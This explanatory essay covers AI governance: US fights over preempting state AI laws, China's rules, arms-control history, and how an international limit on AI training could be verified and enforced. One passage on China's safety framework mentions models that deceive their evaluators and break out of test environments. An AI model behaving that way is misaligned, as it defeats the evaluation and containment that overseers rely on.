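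In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. The executive order could not repeal any state law, and much of the work it required had stalled by May 2026, according to The National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to act, arguing that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026).

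Colorado did weaken its AI law. The original 2024 law, which resembled Europe's high-risk rules, required companies to guard against discrimination by AI in areas such as hiring and lending. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite misgivings about its effect on innovation. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued to block it, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Polis signed a weaker replacement based on notices to the public. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports these events, which suggest that federal pressure can weaken a state's law without preempting it. But Polis already had doubts about the law, so it is hard to say how much the lawsuits mattered.

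Supporters of federal preemption say that state AI rules make the country less competitive. Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that 50 sets of rules "threaten to stifle innovation and jeopardize America's lead in the AI race", according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argued that inconsistent rules cost small companies most and could lead some services to leave strict states. In the same debate, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replied that states can test different approaches for Congress to learn from. The privacy campaigner Alan Butler wrote in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025) that there was no evidence that AI companies were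 unable to comply with state laws.

California offers a partial test of whether AI rules drive developers away. Its frontier AI law has applied throughout 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco. This doesn't show that companies would tolerate a demanding law, because a year is a short time and this law's requirements are light. But companies would gain little by leaving, since the law would probably still cover them as long as they sold their models in California.

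A federal law can preempt state AI rules without weakening regulation. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would freeze state rules on AI development for three years. In exchange, large frontier developers would face independent audits every six months and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million, compared with $1 million in California.

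Their later FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. According to Keith, Fiefia objected that this preemption would last three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI". In November, after the Democrats' election victory, Trahan outlined a version with "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws and leave stricter ones in place. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December. No federal statute yet preempts state AI laws.

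Whether federal rules set a floor or a ceiling matters more for regulatory competition than whether rules are state or federal. A federal floor stops states from undercutting one another, while a ceiling stops any state from setting stricter rules, as California did for car emissions. The California effect depended on permission from Congress, and in June 2025 Congress and Trump revoked federal approval for the state's newest limits on car emissions.

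### China's rules

China has binding rules on AI, as the technology analyst Poe Zhao explained to The Indian Express. A company offering generative AI to the public in mainland China may have to pass a security assessment and file documents with regulators before launch. After launch, it must control content, protect users and label what its AI produces. Regulators can also inspect training data and algorithms. Arguments that regulation will hand the lead to a rival often assume that the rival has no rules.

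These rules do not cover frontier risks in the same way. A national standards committee's AI Safety Governance Framework, now in version 3.0, names recursive self-improvement, models that deceive their evaluators, and models that break out of test environments. It recommends that developers check safety during training, but it is only guidance and gives outside evaluators no legal right to continuing access inside a developer. The binding rules apply only to companies that offer a service to the public, so a company that only publishes an open-weight model may fall outside them.

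Chinese developers must therefore meet some requirements before launch that US law does not impose on their American rivals, but they appear to have no binding duty to hold back a model because of its dangerous abilities. Neither California's law nor New York's directly imposes such a duty. China does have AI rules, but it is roughly true that no major power yet forces its developers to slow down when their models become more capable.

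### Does international competition select among states?

Kenneth Waltz gave the best-known argument that it does in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No world government protects states from one another, so each must look after itself, and states that fail to do this well lose power, wealth or their independence. Waltz borrowed this reasoning from economics, and his states are selected much as Alchian's firms are. He expected competing states to become alike because they copy the most successful, as other armies copied the Prussian general staff after Prussia's nineteenth-century victories.

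On this view, if light regulation helped the United States stay ahead in AI, other governments would either copy it or grow weaker. Europe's programme to cut burdens on business loosely fits that prediction.

The usual objection is that states rarely disappear. Waltz conceded that few states do, while many firms do. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal counted 207 states between 1816 and 2000, of which 66 disappeared, and found that conquest almost never destroyed a state after 1945. Alexander Wendt argued in *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999) that because so few states disappear, imitation and learning explain modern states' similarities better than natural selection does. No government will cease to exist because it required audits of AI models, so if Europe or Colorado loosens its rules, the change will be adaptation rather than natural selection.

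A government that has adapted to competition can later change its position, as Newsom did after the summer's hacking incidents. Governments can also spread new rules by copying each other, as when Illinois passed a transparency law after California and New York did. They copy policies they believe work, but there has been little time to learn which AI policies do.

Waltz's argument is harder to dismiss where governments think AI could decide a war. A state can repeal a strict rule that drives away investment, but if it expects a rival to gain a decisive military advantage, it may not be willing to wait and see whether its caution was a mistake, even if conquest has become rare.

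## What does the history of arms control show about restraint between rivals?

Governments have sometimes accepted limits even on weapons they thought could decide a war. Each government that signed an agreement, like an AI developer today, had reason to fear that a rival would gain from its restraint. Agreements on battleships, germ weapons, missiles and poison gas had very different results. An agreement on chemicals that damage the ozone layer is a useful comparison because it restrained companies competing for profit.

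### Battleships and cruisers

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan began building more battleships than they could comfortably afford. In February 1922 they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. It limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons each of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The signatories scrapped dozens of old and half-built ships and, with a few exceptions, agreed to start no new ones for ten years.

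The treaty provided for no inspections. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that navies relied on spies and newspapers to check compliance, because battleships took years to build and were built in the open. Smaller violations were harder to see. The US aircraft carriers Lexington and Saratoga each displaced about 36,000 tons, above the limit of 33,000, though the US Navy argued that a clause on protective armour allowed the difference. Japan's cruiser Atago was 20 per cent heavier than announced.

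The Washington treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a navy could have. Navies began building cruisers of the maximum size, and a conference in 1927 failed because Britain and the United States could not agree on how many each needed. In 1930 the London Naval Treaty capped cruisers, destroyers and submarines for the three largest navies. By then many Japanese officers regarded Japan's smaller quota as a humiliation. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. For over a decade the powers had spent less on large warships but kept building other weapons.

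### A ban without inspectors

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. The United States had given up its programme in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons and so had little use for biological ones. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any investigation.

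The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme in secret. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

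Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent six years negotiating a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would miss violations, because the same equipment can make vaccines and weapons, and that they would expose the secrets of drug companies and of US defences against germ attack. The convention is still in force and has nearly 190 members, but it has no inspectors.

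### Inspectors at the missile factory

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987, banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Those based in Europe could reach their targets within minutes. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 of the banned missiles and the United States 846.

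Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, US and Soviet inspectors watched the other side destroy its missiles, visited bases at short notice, and kept a permanent post outside one missile factory in each country. The right to inspect ended in 2001, long after the banned missiles had been destroyed. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a new cruise missile in breach of the treaty. Russia denied it and made its own accusations. Five years of talks and some sanctions did not settle the dispute, and the United States withdrew in August 2019. US officials also complained that China, which had never joined the treaty, had built a large force of the kind of missiles it banned.

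### Poison gas

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires members to declare and destroy any they have. An international body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, supervises the destruction and inspects civilian chemical plants. To protect trade secrets, the host of an inspection may cover equipment that has no bearing on compliance. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents that members had declared.

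Undeclared weapons have been a greater problem. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and surrendered about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later concluded that its government had continued to use sarin and chlorine, including in a 2017 attack that killed more than 80 people. Russia announced in 2017 that it had destroyed its whole declared stock. Six months later, someone used Novichok, a nerve agent developed by Soviet scientists, against a former Russian spy in England. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility.

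Members of the convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site on another member's territory, but none has ever done so. Destroying the declared stocks was a large achievement, but it is less clear how much the convention restrains a government that still wants the weapons.

### Chemicals that damage the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 initially required industrialised members to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and aerosol cans. Later amendments required them to stop almost entirely by 1996, and gave poorer countries until 2010.

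Three things encouraged countries to join the Montreal Protocol. Members banned trade in CFCs with non-members, so a country that refused to join would lose suppliers and customers. Richer members paid into a fund that helped poorer ones convert their factories. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes, which they could compete to sell as CFCs were phased out. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had opposed regulation for years but announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs.

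Under the Montreal Protocol, governments report their own figures on ozone-damaging chemicals, and scientists can check them against measurements of the atmosphere. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell. Every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol, and they have phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals it covers.

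### Nuclear weapons after New START

New START, the last treaty limiting the US and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. Signed in 2010, it allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. Russia promised to stay within the limits, and the US government, using its own intelligence, was highly confident that Russia had not exceeded them on any large scale, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the two countries had not reached a deal when the treaty expired.

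There is little sign so far of a rapid build-up. Days after the treaty expired, Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported that the US Navy had begun loading more missiles onto some submarines. The US Air Force said that, if ordered, it could add warheads to its 400 Minuteman III missiles, which carry one each. But in August Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, told Kommersant that he knew of no evidence that the United States had exceeded the treaty's limits (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). Both reports can be true if the extra missiles leave the total below the old ceiling. Russia says it will stay within the limits as long as the United States does.

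On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a "dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement contained no steps towards limits on arsenals. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump wants a treaty that includes China, but China has more than 600 warheads while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, so a freeze at present levels would lock in China's disadvantage. In a small sign of movement, Xi left out China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before it will negotiate.

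### Why monitoring is hard to accept

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare partly because states often refuse inspections that would reveal more than whether they are complying. A visit to check that a base holds no banned missiles also shows how to attack the base. The common explanation is that states fear secret cheating, but Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a state that means to comply could allow inspections. Monitoring must therefore reveal enough to prove compliance, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit the information than keep the deal.

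In a made-up example, state B promises state A that it will not build a certain weapon. Compared with keeping the promise, B gains 30 units if it cheats undetected and loses 10 if A catches it. If q is the chance that A catches it, cheating is worth

30(1 − q) − 10q = 30 − 40q

so B has no reason to cheat once q reaches 75 per cent.

A needs a 75 per cent chance of catching B if it cheats. A's spies and satellites alone provide 30 per cent, so inspectors must add 45 percentage points. However, inspectors also learn B's weaknesses. Without that knowledge, attacking B would leave A 30 units worse off than keeping the deal. Suppose that each percentage point the inspectors add makes an attack worth one unit more to A. Once they have added more than 30 points, A does better by attacking. B can therefore safely allow detection of only up to 60 per cent, so no deal is possible, although both would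 be better off with one.

| Change to the example | Detection A needs | Detection B can safely allow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 60% | No deal |
| Inspectors reveal half as much about B's weaknesses | 75% | 90% | Deal with inspections |
| A's own intelligence catches 50% of cheating | 75% | 80% | Deal with inspections |
| A's own intelligence catches 80% of cheating | 75% | 100% | Deal without inspections |
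| B gains only 10 units from undetected cheating | 50% | 60% | Deal with inspections |

In Coe and Vaynman's full model, the two states bargain repeatedly, and A can respond with an arms build-up as well as an attack. Surprisingly, the model implies that if inspections revealed only whether B was complying, the two sides could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

The table's last row helps explain why a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a total ban. One hidden weapon matters much less when everyone already has 100. Satellites had the effect described in the fourth row. A proposed freeze on nuclear delivery systems failed in 1964, but by 1972 the superpowers could count each other's missile silos from space, and that year they signed the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement (SALT I).

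The INF negotiations resemble the second row. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and US officials eventually concluded that they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would let Soviet inspectors into sensitive US factories. In the second round they proposed constant monitoring of a single factory. They also devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

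Iraq shows what can happen when inspections meant to verify disarmament also threaten a ruler's security. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that hid the weapons programmes also guarded him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. US officials mostly took his obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and this interpretation contributed to the 2003 invasion.

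Coe and Vaynman's documents are good evidence that officials on all sides worried about what inspectors would see, but weaker evidence that this worry decided the outcome. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power between the two rounds of INF talks and wanted better relations with the West, which might have produced a treaty even with cruder inspection. Coe and Vaynman also assume in their model that a state that detects cheating will act on it, and governments have often failed to do so.

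### Do states sign only what they would have done anyway?

Most states keep most of the treaties they sign, and few treaties impose serious penalties. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, the best-known members of what critics call the managerial school, concluded in the 1990s that penalties matter little. In their view, states usually break treaties because the wording is ambiguous, because they lack the means to comply, or because circumstances have changed. They proposed clearer procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness.

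Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance with treaties is high but reject the managerial school's conclusion that enforcement matters little. They compare this reasoning to that of a school-board member who counts wrong notes at concerts, finds that orchestras with fewer rehearsals make no more mistakes, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. Those orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments also choose which treaties to sign, and if they sign only those that require little, they will comply without any threat of punishment.

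Researchers can only observe compliance with the treaties that states chose to make, which creates a statistical selection problem. Downs and colleagues therefore ask how deep a treaty is, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their numerical example, two countries begin with tariffs of 100 per cent. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent will hold if cheating brings two periods of retaliation. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation, because the gain from cheating rises faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

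Cold War arms control offers some support for the view that rivals mostly agree to limits that require little restraint. SALT I froze the number of land-based missile launchers at roughly the level the two sides already had or were building. SALT II, signed in 1979, would have let their total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The INF Treaty and the 1991 START treaty required real cuts with no formal penalties, which seems to favour the managerial school's view that treaties can work without enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so nobody can tell what the Soviets would have done without the treaties.

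Their example of the Montreal Protocol now looks weak. They called it shallow because most of the cuts in CFCs came before it was ratified. But companies may have made those cuts because they saw the treaty coming, and members went on to eliminate almost all CFCs. Scott Barrett, an economist whose earlier work they cited, later argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the trade bans changed countries' incentives, so that each wanted to join once enough others had. This counts against calling the protocol shallow, but it supports their claim that deep cooperation needs consequences for those who refuse it.

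Defenders of treaties also object that a treaty can change a state's plans, which researchers later use to judge what the state "would have done anyway". The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points out that the United States and Russia both designed their nuclear modernisation programmes on the assumption that neither would exceed New START's limits. If they remain near those limits now, the treaty may never have constrained them, or it may have shaped their forces for years to come.

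Statistical studies have tried to separate the effects of agreements from governments' reasons for joining them. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments which accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting payments abroad were less likely to impose restrictions. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that most of this difference disappeared once she accounted for which governments chose to accept the rule. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared governments that had been similar before the choice, and still found an effect. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found that members of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty were less likely to seek nuclear weapons, even after allowing for their reasons for joining. These methods can only adjust for motives that researchers can measure or model, and a government's private intention never to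 build a bomb is hard to measure.

The evidence suggests that some treaties change behaviour, but a high rate of compliance does not show which ones. A shallow treaty may still be worth having in a stag hunt, where each rival needs only reassurance that the other will hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, such a treaty mostly records what the signatories were already willing to do.

### Where the competition goes

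Rivals who accept a limit on one weapon often compete harder with another.

| What the agreement limited | Where competition or production continued |
|---|---|
| Battleships (Washington, 1922) | Cruisers |
| Missile launchers (SALT I, 1972) | Warheads on each missile |
| Ground-launched missiles (INF, 1987) | Missiles of similar range on ships and aircraft |
| CFCs (Montreal, 1987) | Hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate |
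| Deployed strategic warheads (New START, 2010) | Short-range nuclear weapons and new delivery systems |

The limits did not cause all of this. The United States had begun putting several warheads on each missile in 1970, two years before SALT I, and would probably have continued without it. Shifting to something an agreement doesn't restrict also doesn't always defeat its purpose. Cruisers were cheaper than battleships, and the new refrigerants protected the ozone layer. The naval powers agreed to limit cruisers too in 1930, and members of the Montreal Protocol agreed in 2016 to reduce the new refrigerants. An agreement is more likely to keep up with such shifts if its members meet regularly and can add to the list of what it restricts. A cap on the computing power used to train AI models would face the same difficulty if developers could make progress by other means.

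### What happens after detection

The strategist Fred Iklé asked in a 1961 article, *After Detection—What?*, what a government would do once it caught a rival cheating. In the 1920s and 1930s, US officials knew of or suspected some of Japan's naval violations, but domestic politics discouraged them from responding. The United States detected a Russian missile test that it considered a breach of the INF Treaty, and its strongest response was to leave the treaty, which also freed Russia from the limit. After investigators found that the Syrian government had used chemical weapons, Russia vetoed an extension of their mandate, and members of the Chemical Weapons Convention did not suspend Syria's vote until 2021.

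NIPP (2026), a US think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to confront violators because it wants to keep negotiations going. This may be reasonable when the violation is small, but a rival that expects this reluctance can keep its violations small enough to go unchallenged.

Rules on oil tankers show how detection and enforcement can work together. From 1954 an international agreement limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea. The discharges were hard for inspectors to see, and ships exceeded the limit many times over. In 1978 governments began requiring tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. Inspectors in port could easily check for the tanks and detain ships without them, which cost an owner about $20,000 a day. Nearly all owners complied. The managerial school presents this as a success for openness, while Downs and colleagues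 reply that the threat of detention was essential. Both are probably right, since detention would have been useless against violations that nobody could see.

### When interests change

Signatories rarely want the same thing from a treaty. Maurer (2018) distinguishes three aims in *The Purposes of Arms Control*: reducing weapons, making war less likely, and gaining an advantage over the other side. One treaty can serve all three, which makes it easier to sign but also means that a signatory may lose interest for reasons unrelated to cheating.

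In *What History Can Teach* (2020), James Cameron describes Cold War arms control as partly a joint effort by the United States and the Soviet Union to protect their dominance of world politics. Such a bargain requires two dominant powers. In *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, Kroenig and Marine (2026) cite a projection that China will have 1,500 warheads by 2035 and conclude that treaties between the United States and Russia alone are no longer adequate. The US refusal to prolong New START's limits follows the same reasoning, which would apply even if Russia had fully complied with the treaty.

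The naval limits also lost Japan's support when its leaders came to value expansion in Asia above savings and good relations with the West. Support for the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, grew over time. Companies that built factories for the substitutes gained a reason to want CFCs banned everywhere, and governments that had paid to convert their industries did not want to compete with countries that had not. Arms control treaties seldom create supporters of this kind, because weapons makers have few substitutes to sell.

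## Could an international limit on AI development be monitored and agreed?

A limit on AI would be harder to check than limits on battleships or missiles, which inspectors could monitor by counting ships in a dockyard or standing at a factory gate. Computers look the same from outside whether they are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. Inspections can also reveal a rival's secrets, a problem that stopped many weapons agreements. The problem is acute for AI, since anyone who copies a model's parameters has the model.

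### What outsiders can observe

Hardware is the easiest part of AI development to monitor. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures most of the advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML sells. Governments can use production and sales records to estimate how many chips exist and where they went, although resale and smuggling make these estimates less reliable.

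Large data centres also use a lot of electricity. The H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022 that researchers often use as a unit of computing power, draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the server and cooling. A site with 100,000 H100s needs 140 megawatts, which is more electricity than 100,000 American homes use, and satellites can photograph its cooling equipment and power lines. But 16 H100s need only about 22 kilowatts, which an ordinary office building can supply.

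A government can tell from chip counts and power readings that computers are running, but not what they are being used for. For that, it needs the developer's records of its data, code and training runs, or information from people who have seen the work. Some US companies have allowed evaluators to work inside them, but a rival government would want evidence that didn't depend on a company's invitation.

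### Six layers of verification

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, worked out how states could check rules on projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. A typical rule might require developers to test whether a model helps people to make weapons of mass destruction before they release it widely. Inspectors would have to answer four questions:

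- Did the developer produce its models in the way it reports?
- Do those models have the properties that the rule requires?
- Does the reported work account for everything that known data centres did?
- Are there hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips?

Baker and colleagues propose six largely separate ways of answering them, which they call layers.

| Layer | What it could reveal | What exists now |
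|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | What each chip ran, from logs that the chip keeps | Some features are common, but rival states could not yet trust them |
| Taps on the network between chips | Work that doesn't match the developer's report | Inspectors still need suitable taps and ways to interpret the data |
| Sensors such as power meters | Computing that the reported work doesn't explain | Inspectors still need tamper-proof equipment and better tests for faked records |
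| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about | Governments could start them now |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts of the work | Inspectors in other fields already use them |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, secret projects and false reports | Intelligence agencies already do this work |

The power-meter layer relies on the developer's records of each training run, including copies of the model saved along the way. Inspectors repeat selected stretches of the run on a small computer cluster that both sides trust and check that the results match. They then estimate how much computing all the reported work should have taken and compare that with what the meters recorded. A gap suggests that the chips were also doing unreported work.

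The calculations would have to be very accurate. For example, a data centre running 10,000 H100s at 40 per cent of their peak speed for 90 days would perform about 3 × 10^25 operations. If a treaty banned training runs above 10^24 operations, an error of just over 3 per cent in that total could hide a prohibited run. Baker and colleagues expect features inside chips to eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but inspectors could add taps and sensors to chips already in use.

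Such devices could ease the secrecy problem by analysing the data confidentially and reporting to the other side only whether the developer has complied. But both sides have to trust the device, and American and Chinese officials may each doubt a security feature designed or made in the other's country. Baker and colleagues conclude that until researchers make substantial progress on the technical layers, states could probably get around them.

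For now, an agreement would depend mostly on whistleblowers, interviews and spies. If each of the six layers had a 30 per cent chance of exposing a violation, independently of the others, these three human layers together would expose it 66 per cent of the time, and all six would do so 88 per cent of the time. In the worked arms-control example, a deal needed a 75 per cent chance of exposing a violation. The chances are unlikely to be fully independent, though, because a small and loyal team could keep its secret from interviewers and also produce no whistleblowers.

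Baker and colleagues warn that verification could also leak sensitive information and concentrate power, especially if a device that monitors chips can switch them off. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. They add that a verifiable rule can still fail. For example, inspectors might prove that a developer used fewer operations than a treaty allows without showing that the resulting model is safe.

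### A draft treaty to stop superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, has long warned that AI much more capable than people could cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, four of its researchers, including Scher and Abecassis, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards such AI, possibly for decades. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify the halt.

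The agreement would sort new training runs by size:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |

The cap is a hundredth of the threshold at which California's law applies, and a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computing as the cap would allow, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times as much. People could keep using existing models, and developers could build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

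Anyone who owned more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their peak speed, they would take about four years to perform 10^24 operations but only two weeks to perform 10^22. The limit on unmonitored chips would therefore help enforce the ban on the largest training runs much more than the monitoring of medium-sized ones.

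Governments would have to find the chips that companies have already bought, using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity data, intelligence and short-notice inspections. Tracking only new chips would be easier, but Scher and colleagues reject this because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, even if they are a small share of the total. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the monitored facilities. Better security features inside chips could later reduce the need for visits.

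The agreement would also ban research that makes general AI more capable or the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues say they are "not excited" about this ban, but think a limit on computing would fail without it. They expect monitoring to be feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Governments would interview those researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence.

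Members would first use diplomacy, export controls and economic sanctions against a country that refused to join or broke the rules. If those failed, they could disrupt its AI development by other means. This might work against most countries, but the United States and China would be the first members of the council that runs the agreement. If one of them broke the agreement, the other would have few options it doesn't already have.

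Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal has serious drawbacks. The world would lose the benefits of more capable AI, industry and financial markets would suffer, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections might leak secrets. Governments could abuse the power to track researchers and chips, although Scher and colleagues think a race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule. Their proposal leaves existing chips in place, so a state that openly quit the agreement could quickly resume training. If members scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild them, but people would lose the AI they already use.

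Whether states would accept these burdens depends on how dangerous they think superintelligence is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, once the risk is large enough, each competitor prefers to stop if the other does too. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government was worried enough by mid-2025, and propose starting with smaller steps to build confidence. They argue against waiting for clear evidence of danger, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and controlling the use of a dangerous model is harder than preventing its training.

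### How quickly a fixed limit erodes

A limit on computation is easier to check than a limit on ability, but it weakens over time because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the computation needed falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years a fixed cap allows models that would originally have needed r^t times the cap. If it falls threefold each year, for example, that is nine times the cap after two years.

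Anson Ho and colleagues estimated the threefold rate in a 2024 study of language models from 2012 to 2023. In 2025, Ho and other researchers compared models on a scale that combines many benchmarks, and their estimates were higher but broadly consistent with earlier work. That December, Aaron Scher, who worked on the draft treaty, published an analysis of the least computation any model had needed to reach a given score. He estimated that this amount fell between 16-fold and 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025, but warned that his quick analysis might contain major mistakes.

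| Yearly fall in computing needed | After two years, a fixed cap admits what once took | Time until a cap of 10^24 admits what once took 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9 times as much | 4.2 years |
| 16-fold | 256 times as much | 20 months |
| 60-fold | 3,600 times as much | 13 months |

The rates differ partly because they measure different things. Scher's figures include improvements that developers make after the main stage of training, as well as models that learned from stronger ones. A treaty that stopped the strongest models from improving would limit how much other models could learn from them. Another 2025 study, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, found that much of the measured progress since 2012 appears only at large scale, and that small models had improved far more slowly than people assumed. A strict cap might therefore erode more slowly than the table suggests, although AI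 systems that speed up research could make it erode faster.

To hold ability constant, the treaty's members would have to keep lowering the cap. At the threefold rate, it would fall from 10^24 operations to 10^22 in just over four years. Sixteen unmonitored H100s can perform that many in two weeks. Eventually inspectors would have to watch ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable even if it were possible. This is their main reason for restricting research. They also worry about sudden advances, citing Ho's estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2.

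The same erosion affects domestic laws. A developer that reaches frontier performance with fewer than 10^26 operations falls outside California's law.

### How long a limit on a few companies would last

A limit that covered only the leading companies would also lose its effect as others caught up. Sebastian Raschka's December estimate put the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, about three months behind the best closed ones. If a rule froze the closed models and open-weight developers kept their present pace, the open-weight models would catch up in about three months and then take the lead. Scher and colleagues estimated that a US pause would last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A US-Chinese pause without enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years.

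But the followers might not keep up their pace, because they learn from the leaders. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that on 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to do this, probably with their government's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless. If the firms depend heavily on distillation, a freeze on American models would slow them too, and the limit would last longer than three months.

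Even a temporary limit can be useful. Three months would be enough for some extra safety tests, though not for a long research programme. But once a developer has released an open-weight model, nobody can recall the copies or monitor what people do with them, so a later agreement cannot restore the earlier limit.

### Deterrence by sabotage

States might restrain each other without signing an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, argued that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain lasting dominance through it. The sabotage might start with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, move to physical attacks on data centres. Each state would expect this and hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues called this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction,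 after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and thought it already described the position of the great powers.

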